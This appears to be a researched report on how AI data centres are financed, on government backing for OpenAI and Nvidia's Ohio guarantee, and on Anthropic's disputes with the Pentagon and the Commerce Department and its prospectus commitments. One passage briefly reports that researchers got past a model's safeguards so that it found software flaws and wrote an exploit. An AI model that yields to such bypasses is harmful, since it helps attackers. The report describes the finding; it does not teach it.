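OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025 that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips, according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). She said a government could provide "the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would make borrowing cheaper and let a project carry more debt. The interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment,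 and Friar answered, "Exactly." She added that nothing of the kind was under way. The news agency AFP, in SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), connected the idea to the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres, which worries lenders.

Friar withdrew the remark that evening. Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." In the post, which Dataconomy reproduced, Sacks argued that the United States had at least five major frontier model developers and that others would replace any that failed. He wanted the government to concentrate on permits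 and power.

Altman published a longer explanation the same day, which CIOL (2025) quoted at length. He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail". But he was open to governments building and owning computing capacity for their own purposes, and to government loan guarantees for American chip factories, which OpenAI had discussed.

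Altman also defended committing early, arguing that too little computing power was a likelier and more serious danger to OpenAI than too much. That may well be true for OpenAI and its shareholders, who keep the profits if demand is high. A lender earns the same interest whether demand is twice the forecast or only matches it, but may lose most of the loan if demand is half the forecast. OpenAI and a lender can therefore disagree about whether to build even if they accept the same forecast.

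Sacks's post ruled out a bailout, which, unlike a backstop, isn't promised in advance. Officials also indicated that they weren't considering guarantees for AI infrastructure loans, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). Sacks's reasoning is convincing if one company fails through bad management, because a rival could take over its customers and perhaps its buildings. It is less convincing if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because all five developers would then be in trouble at once.

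### What OpenAI had asked for in October

Nine days before Friar's remark, OpenAI had sent the White House the letter in which it also asked for 100 gigawatts of new power a year. Critics soon read the letter and the remark together, and some confused the requests made in each.

| Form of help | Who would receive it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-factory tax credit, extended to new kinds of project | Owners of AI data centres, and makers of AI servers, grid parts and chip-making supplies | Requested in the letter |
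| Grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees | Manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment and producers of metals and chip inputs | Requested in the letter |
| Loan guarantees for chip factories | Chip makers | Discussed, according to Altman |
| Federal guarantee of data-centre debt | Lenders to the data centres OpenAI uses | Raised by Friar, withdrawn the same day |

The credit in the first row is the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created in 2022 to bring chip factories to the United States. The letter doesn't mention a rate, but the law sets it at 35% for property put into use from 2026. A company that spent $10 billion on a qualifying data centre could take $3.5 billion off its tax bill. That is eleven times the worked example's expected cost of guaranteeing a $10 billion loan for a year, and taxpayers would bear the cost of the credit even if the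 data centre did well. If every dollar of Stargate's planned $500 billion had qualified, the credit would have come to $175 billion. SiliconANGLE expected OpenAI to be among the largest beneficiaries. Oracle and SoftBank own the computers at most Stargate sites, so much of OpenAI's gain would have come through lower rent.

Altman's denial is consistent with the letter, because its loan guarantees were for manufacturers. But OpenAI wanted taxpayers to pay part of the cost of data centres, and the tax credit could easily have cost them more than the guarantee that caused the uproar. Lehane's reasons were cheaper capital, faster building and the need to counter Chinese subsidies, which are the fourth and fifth steps of the developers' argument. He does not try to show in the passage on tax credits that more compute yields better AI.

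Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and the White House science office on 18 November. She was right that OpenAI had sought the tax credit for data centres, but she overstated its request under the Defense Production Act when she wrote that it had asked for loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its own data-centre investments. OpenAI had suggested using that law to help manufacturers expand, which would benefit data centres only indirectly, through quicker deliveries of equipment such as transformers.

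Neither of the two main bills on the credit would grant the request. One would add materials used to make chips, and the other would cover chip factories in space, according to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. In August 2026 the leaders of the Senate's tax committee promised to work for an extension, but only to support semiconductor manufacturing, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*. Without an extension, the credit won't apply to projects that begin construction after 31 December 2026.

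Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says the existing credit already subsidises data centres and urges Congress to let it expire. That description has some merit, because the factories that receive the credit make chips for data centres. How much AI developers benefit depends on whether chip makers lower their prices, which they have little reason to do while chips are scarce.

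### Nvidia as guarantor

OpenAI found a private guarantor in Nvidia. On 26 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing about $250 billion in guarantees for a campus in southern Ohio. The guarantees would cover the lease and the debt but not the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Nvidia was also discussing up to $350 billion of finance for OpenAI's chip purchases. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day's trading, according to Hong (2026), *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*.

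The companies signed a smaller deal on 17 August. SB Energy will build and own the campus, partly on federal land at the former Portsmouth enrichment plant, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia guarantees part of the obligations on the first 4.25 gigawatts and may extend its support to the other 3.75. In return the campus will run only on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already included SoftBank and OpenAI.

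News reports give the campus's size as either 8 or 10 gigawatts, and *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) uses both figures. They differ because SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation to supply 8 gigawatts of computing capacity (Nvidia, 2026). OpenAI is leasing the 8 gigawatts. On that count, its contracted capacity in the United States is about 14 gigawatts rather than 16, and its announced capacity is about 21 rather than 23.

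In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia explained its role by saying that large cloud companies can borrow on their own credit, while AI developers are growing faster than their balance sheets can support. For these developers, Nvidia wrote, more compute means "more intelligence, more products, more users and more revenue", which extends the scaling premise to commercial growth. Lenders were evidently not convinced enough to finance the campus on OpenAI's credit alone, since OpenAI needed Nvidia's guarantee.

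Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the guarantee to a car lease, in which someone promises that the car will keep a certain value. It works in this order:

1. OpenAI stops paying rent or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy looks for another tenant at the same rent.
3. If it finds none, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum and what SB Energy recovers, up to $105 billion in total.
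5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

If the guaranteed minimum for one building were $6 billion and a new lease were worth $4 billion, Nvidia would pay the $2 billion difference. Dina slightly overstates the contrast between the buildings and OpenAI, because Nvidia says its support also covers defined portions of the lease and power payments. Nvidia can also take over the lease, or wait up to a year while it pays some of the project's costs, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*. The guarantee takes effect in stages from 2028, as buildings open, and ends early if OpenAI earns a good credit rating.

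OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is worth least when Nvidia would need it, because an insolvent company can't repay much. If OpenAI defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, other tenants would also be scarce and Nvidia's chip sales would be falling. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is weakest when the guarantee falls due. Nvidia argues that its chips suit any customer and that someone else could use the site. Microsoft did take 900 megawatts next to OpenAI's site at Abilene after OpenAI dropped its expansion, but that was during a shortage.

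Most of the drop from $250 billion to $105 billion probably reflects the smaller first phase rather than a retreat. If the July figure covered the whole campus, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion in the signed deal. Extending the August terms to all 8 gigawatts would raise the cap to almost $200 billion.

Nvidia has a good reason to accept the risk. It expects each generation of chips in the site's first phase, which could go through several generations in 20 years, to bring in $150–200 billion. A government guarantor would get no chip sales, only taxes and perhaps a strategic benefit.

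OpenAI will start paying for each part of the campus only when SB Energy finishes it (OpenAI, 2026). The first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the total, should be ready in 2028, and the rest by 2032 if permits, environmental reviews and financing come through. Until then, the contract binds OpenAI only weakly. StorageReview lists OpenAI ending the lease among the events that release Nvidia from its guarantee, which suggests that OpenAI can exit in some way, though its announcement gives no terms for doing so. Stopping the campus would cost far less in 2027 than in 2033, when OpenAI would be paying for finished buildings and Nvidia would be liable for part of the rent.

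### Oracle's $20 billion

Oracle, which is building most of OpenAI's other American sites, raised money on its own credit. On 28 October 2026 it told investors it would seek no more than $20 billion from the markets for its 2027–2030 investment plan, excluding refinancing. It raised almost all of that the following week by selling about $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes. On 20 November Oracle said it had "all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI", according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*.

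The $20 billion is about 7% of OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle. Oracle also counts on credit from its suppliers, and on hardware and advance payments from its customers. These reduce the cash Oracle needs upfront, but supplier credit is still debt, and only customers with spare cash can pay in advance. Oracle expects at least $30 billion of free cash flow in its 2029 financial year and plans to fund its own growth from that year on.

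"Fully funded" therefore means that Oracle expects to be able to build what it promised, not that OpenAI will be able to pay. The notes carry interest of 7% to 8.65%, or $700–865 million a year on $10 billion. The last mature in 2046, long after OpenAI's five-year contract ends. If OpenAI fails or leaves, Oracle still owes the interest, and its shareholders bear losses before its lenders do.

### Circular financing

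Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer money, or helps it to borrow, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for any AI. Nvidia has helped a young customer to grow if users later pay enough for what the chips produce, but otherwise Nvidia's shareholders have paid for the chips.

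Critics worry that such deals make demand look larger than it is. Hong describes the Ohio campus as a test of whether AI can bring in enough outside revenue to justify spending that the industry finances itself. The deals also concentrate risk, because Nvidia now supplies OpenAI, has invested in its landlord and guarantees its lease. A default by OpenAI would hurt Nvidia in all three roles.

Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular, saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease". It has a point, because unlike the investment in the example, the guarantee gives OpenAI no cash, and Nvidia pays nothing if OpenAI keeps up its rent. Suppliers in other industries also routinely finance their customers, as in the car leases to which Dina compares the deal. OpenAI had real customers too, and expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion.

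But the denial doesn't explain where the rent will come from. OpenAI says it will pay with revenue and with capital raised from investors, and Nvidia has been one of those investors. The share of OpenAI's computing bill that its customers cover would settle the matter. If that share rises towards 100%, the charge of artificial demand will be hard to sustain, even if many suppliers also own stock in OpenAI.

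Nvidia is also trying to bring in money from outside the industry. In August it joined six financial institutions to set up financing platforms that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. It may help that staff at the SEC, the American markets regulator, concluded in July that certain data-centre debt falls outside a rule that makes firms keep part of the risk when they package loans and sell them to investors. Congress ordered the rule after the 2008 financial crisis so that these firms would care whether the loans were sound. Outside money makes the financing less circular, but it also spreads losses more widely if demand fails.

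### Whether the state is already a guarantor

Some critics think taxpayers back the debt regardless of what Sacks and Altman wrote. Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that the state would have to step in. Her letter cites Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak's essay *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business*.

The claim that OpenAI does this on purpose is hard to support, because a company that wanted only chips and data centres would sign much the same contracts. The claim that lenders expect a rescue is easier to test, because that expectation lowers interest rates much as a written guarantee does. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed for years at rates close to the government's own, although no law guaranteed their debt. The government rescued them in 2008.

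In 2026, lenders required Nvidia's support for SB Energy's project and charged Oracle, another OpenAI supplier, at least 7%. They probably would not have insisted on these terms if they had been sure that Washington would cover OpenAI's debts, so the terms are fairly good evidence against an implicit guarantee of OpenAI itself. They are weaker evidence against an implicit guarantee of the companies around it, since a bank may accept Nvidia's guarantee partly because it believes that no government would let the largest chip maker collapse along with its lenders. Sacks's refusal doesn't rule out such a rescue, because an adviser's post does not bind later governments.

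Public bodies have a direct interest in the Ohio campus, though none of the published terms makes the Treasury responsible for its debt. According to The Straits Times, the government controls the campus's power supply, which Japan is helping to fund under a trade deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped decide which company would get it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all shown interest, so federal officials were choosing among rival developers less than a year after Altman argued that governments shouldn't pick winners.

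Local government would take on some of the risk that demand falls short. In November, Pike County (2026) proposed exempting each data-centre building from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy and its partners would pay schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion, of which only $120 million is fixed. The rest would be paid at about $5.4 million a year for each of the seventeen planned buildings that is operating. If only two were operating, local bodies would get about $11 million a year instead of $92 million.

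## AI companies as national assets: the "strategic compute" letter and Anthropic's dispute with Washington

Lutnick helped to choose which developer would get a campus on federal land in Ohio. A government that does this treats that developer somewhat like a national champion, a private company that a state favours because officials think it serves national aims. Airbus is the usual example, since several European governments backed it so that Europe could build its own airliners.

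A national champion differs from a government contractor or a regulated utility in how vague its obligations are. A contractor sells what its contract specifies, and either side can decline the next contract. A utility gets a monopoly over an area and in return must serve everyone there at prices a regulator approves. A champion may receive cheap finance, diplomatic help or lenient rules without any document specifying what it owes in return, so the state can decide that later. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

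From 2024 onwards, OpenAI increasingly presented its products and needs as matters of national security. It doesn't call itself a national champion, however, and Altman has argued against governments picking winners.

### From democratic AI to strategic assets

In July 2024 Altman argued in a Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would lead and use it to tighten their hold on power. He asked for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports, and new international norms.

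OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 used the same contrast with China to support narrower requests. It described DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, and warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lost the right to learn from copyrighted work. Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI for training on their work, so whether or not it was right about China, the policy it recommended would also have helped it in court.

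Two months later the company launched "OpenAI for Countries", which offered to help foreign governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with Washington. It expected partner countries to invest in Stargate's American sites as well. The first project was in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several American suppliers planned a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

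The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so "democratic" could only describe the supplier of the AI there. Building a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi is also hard to reconcile with the fourth step of the developers' argument, that a country must build at home. OpenAI in effect answered that a government that can't get American AI will get Chinese AI instead. That is a reasonable case for exports, but it would justify selling to almost any government.

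OpenAI also changed what it called strategic. In a June 2025 letter to a House working group, the company called infrastructure "the backbone of democratic AI leadership", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025). In October it called electricity "a strategic asset", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* reported. In a submission on scientific research, OpenAI compared compute to particle accelerators and telescopes, instruments that governments usually pay for. By May 2026 it was calling the models themselves strategic assets.

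### The letter to Congress

On 26 May 2026 Lehane (2026) wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses of Congress about "strategic compute". He meant a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff with which the government could run the most advanced models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier models are strategic assets. They speed up science, strengthen cyber defence and affect the balance of power between states.
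2. The government can benefit from them only if it can run them securely, where and when it needs them.
3. Models improve within months, but new compute takes much longer to put in place.
4. So the government should secure today the compute it will need tomorrow, as it once did with oil.

Lehane is writing about inference, so he barely relies on the claim that more compute yields more capable AI. He assumes rapid progress and asks who will be ready to use it. He also measures AI's worth by national security rather than revenue, so he does not need the second step of the developers' argument, that added capability is worth more than it costs.

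As evidence that models are strategic, Lehane cites OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture in geometry the week before and a "sharp jump" from one generation of models to the next in the ability to attack and defend critical infrastructure. The second matters far more to a government. To show the value of having compute ready, he points to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado. This is good evidence that a computer can be useful for models developed after it was built. It is also evidence that an ordinary research computer can give the government this capability, though Lehane calls Los Alamos an exception and says the government has underinvested.

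The fact that models change faster than infrastructure can be built doesn't tell a government how much computing capacity to buy. If models change every few months, nobody knows how many chips a model released in three years will need, or what kind. Koomey's objection to commercial forecasts applies here too, but a government has no sales figures from which to learn that it has bought too much.

The letter calls for compute "under government control", which could run any developer's models, and leaves the method to Congress and the administration. It does not ask Congress to buy from OpenAI. This is consistent with Altman's statement in November 2025 that he was open to governments owning computing capacity. However, a government that owns chips would still need models to run on them, and every AI product that Lehane names is OpenAI's.

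### Oil keeps, chips age

Lehane draws a comparison to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, crude oil that the United States has stored in underground salt caverns since the 1970s in case of an embargo. He concedes that there are "distinctions". The one that adds most to the cost is that oil bought today will still be usable in twenty years, while chips wear out and become inadequate for newer models.

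If the government buys $9 billion of chips and replaces them every five years, it will make four purchases over twenty years. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, maintaining the original amount will take about $11 billion across all four purchases. But a government that wants to keep running the newest models will probably need more computing power with each replacement. If it spends $9 billion each time, the total is $36 billion, before electricity and staff. An oil reserve with the same initial cost needs only storage and upkeep, and the government can sell the oil at the end.

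Lehane wants "refreshable" compute and writes that the problem goes beyond "a one time funding request". He is describing recurring purchases with no set end, which would cost more than a single purchase. They would give chip makers and model developers a permanent customer and a reason to defend the budget.

Idle chips would also be a waste, so agencies would presumably use them every day and have to push less urgent work aside in an emergency. A closer precedent is the Pentagon's Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft for emergencies and get government business in peacetime. A similar deal with cloud companies would leave the cost of ageing chips with firms that have other customers for them. It would suit classified work less well, because agencies can't move secret data to an ordinary commercial data centre at short notice.

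The oil comparison is strongest if foreign supply stops. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan. A blockade would not switch off chips already in the United States, whereas a country that stops receiving oil soon runs out of it. But chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and if nobody could get better ones, a government stock would stay useful for longer. A reserve of chips would therefore hold its value best in the crisis that it was meant for. (In October 2025 OpenAI had proposed a reserve of the raw materials for AI systems, as SiliconANGLE reported. Metals keep, so the comparison with oil fits that idea better.)

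Lehane bases his case for urgency on a New York Times report of 22 May. According to its headline, the White House approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. At the $50 billion per gigawatt implied by OpenAI's Stargate pledge, that would pay for about 180 megawatts, slightly less than Abilene had running that April. Even with White House approval, Congress has to appropriate the money. The government publishes only totals for its intelligence budget, so outsiders may never learn how much of the $9 billion Congress provided.

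### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had also told Washington that American security depended on AI, and it had gone further than most in serving the security agencies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, that the company held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

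That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

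Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, which built Anthropic's largest campus, also sells cloud services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's ban, read literally, threatened Anthropic's supply of compute as well as its sales.

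The Pentagon then made two formal designations under separate laws, and the Commerce Department took a third action in June. The table shows the position as of late November 2026.

| Action | Legal basis | Government's main ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, 3 March | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | An untrustworthy supplier could sabotage or disable its model | Ruled unlawful on 27 August |
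| Supply-chain designation, 3 March | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Continued use of Claude endangers military systems | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related rules | Users could bypass the safeguards on a model with strong cyber abilities | Lifted on 30 June |

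The Jerusalem Post described Anthropic as the first American company publicly designated under a procurement law meant to keep out foreign saboteurs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had wanted a say in operational decisions, and had grown "hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, a day after the designation, he told Amodei in an email about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

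Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rejected these grounds. By then, no one disputed that Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the designation, because a company is unlikely to be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

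The appeals court in Washington, which handles challenges under the 2018 act, reached the opposite result. Its majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The wording of the two laws probably explains some of the difference, since Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary" while the 2018 act covers manipulation by any person. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

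The two rulings agree on more than their outcomes suggest. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. She struck down the punishment that went beyond refusing to buy, including the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The appeals court's ruling supports a narrower restriction, on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

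Thayer (2026) made the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. That is a strong reason to buy from someone else but a weaker one for the label, because simply not renewing the contract would have removed the same uncertainty, and Amodei had offered to help with the move to another supplier.

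Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A group of trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also filed one. After the ruling, CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of greater uncertainty for every contractor.

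### Export controls on two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. The Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic began when researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

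On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even an employee in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit. It ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so others can check the result.

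The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, apart from its weights or source code, and had long advised companies that remote access to software isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the order. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and weren't required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

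Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promised earlier government access to major new models, staff to work beside official testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government research. Anthropic offered this compute while settling its dispute with the government, a month after Lehane, from another developer, had asked Congress to pay for government compute.

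### Contracts and control

OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar claims about national need, but these did not determine how the government treated either company. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had other vendors who didn't raise such concerns. As long as several companies make comparable models, a state can favour whichever accepts its terms.

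Government officials also found Anthropic hard to do without. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on an earlier version of Mythos. The National Security Agency was starting to use that version, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. On 3 September the Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Curi wrote that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company. A government that depends on a supplier may protect it or try to control it, and different departments were doing both at once.

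OpenAI was on better terms with Washington but still faced government control. Mayer Brown describes another developer that, on the day Mythos was partially cleared, limited its own new models to trusted partners at the government's request, calling this a short-term step. The process was voluntary, but the order to Anthropic two weeks earlier had shown that the government could issue an order instead.

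The case for treating frontier AI as a national asset is strongest in cyber defence. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If attackers will have such a model within months, power companies and government agencies need to find their own flaws first, and those that handle secrets need secure computers for the work. Private demand won't produce enough of that capacity, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. The state also has reason to act because the country depends on Taiwan's chip factories, and no single company can protect it from the effects of a blockade. Neither reason requires the state to favour a particular developer.

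Critics fear that officials will come to see a developer's success as their own. An agency that has bought chips to run one company's model, and relies on that model for defence, would be worse off if a regulator withdrew it. The June episode is evidence against a simple version of this fear, because Commerce restricted a model three days after its release, even though Anthropic said the model served hundreds of millions of people. But Commerce acted on one company by letter, and the restrictions ended after private talks, so other developers had to guess what would lead to the same treatment.

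The race with China can also become a reason to put off oversight. In his letter, Lehane describes models that increasingly threaten critical infrastructure and asks for compute to run better defensive ones, but he proposes no duties for the developers who build such models. Two months later, there was a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Public Citizen responded with an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), complaining that frontier developers faced no binding federal standards. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), members of Congress told Altman that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days.

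A country could buy compute for its defenders and regulate developers at the same time. Even while Anthropic objected to the June order, it wanted the government to have the legal power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would apply equally to companies the administration liked and those it disliked, and companies would know in advance what the state could demand.

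## Anthropic's prospectus: what its compute contracts commit it to

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, which American law required because the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. The document, known as an S-1 after the regulator's form, lists Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon among the risks to investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that it also lists the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

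Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so Anthropic's S-1 is better evidence than the leaks and interviews that most of the figures for OpenAI come from. It is also the fullest public record of what an AI developer owes. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, adding third-quarter results and a total for its commitments.

### Compute as a reason to buy and as a risk

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its ability to develop and run frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Anthropic presents this scaling premise as a risk because it competes for chips with much richer companies, including its own suppliers.

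The same dependence is part of the case for buying the shares. Anthropic wrote that customers had consistently wanted more than its compute could serve, and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. It made a similar argument in April, when it described a deal for Google's AI chips (TPUs) as part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" and gave customer growth as the main reason (Anthropic, 2026). An investor could accept this argument without believing in scaling laws, because it requires only that people keep paying for Claude.

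The accounts are the best public evidence so far on the second step of the developers' argument, that added capability is worth more than it costs. In the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated. Quarterly revenue had grown from $376 million to $11.6 billion. Anthropic also reported an operating profit of $974 million, the first in the six quarters shown. (Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but about nine-tenths of that came from revaluing convertible notes as the company's own value rose, and cost no cash.)

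The fall to 48 cents partly reflects timing. Anthropic had ordered its capacity in advance, and revenue then grew faster than the cost of that capacity. In the third quarter, a lot of new capacity arrived at once, and compute cost rose relative to revenue. Revenue grew by 47% to $17.0 billion, but compute cost grew by 77% to $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, largely because of $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This shows how quickly a developer can go from profit to loss even when its sales are growing fast, though one quarter isn't enough to show that the returns on compute are falling.

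### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic rents almost everything it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The table lists the main commitments, with terms mostly from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

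| Commitment | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon, cloud services | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft, cloud services | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it hasn't delivered |
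| SpaceXAI, Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom, leases of TPU systems | About $161 billion | Five years | – |
| "Anthropic Direct" leases | $125.2 billion, without interest | Five years | – |
| More TPU compute, from Google and others | Estimated $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and other conditions |

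Some rows may overlap, so adding them up could count the same commitment twice. Anthropic Direct is the company's name for leasing chips itself and having partners run them in dedicated buildings, so it may include some of the Broadcom leases.

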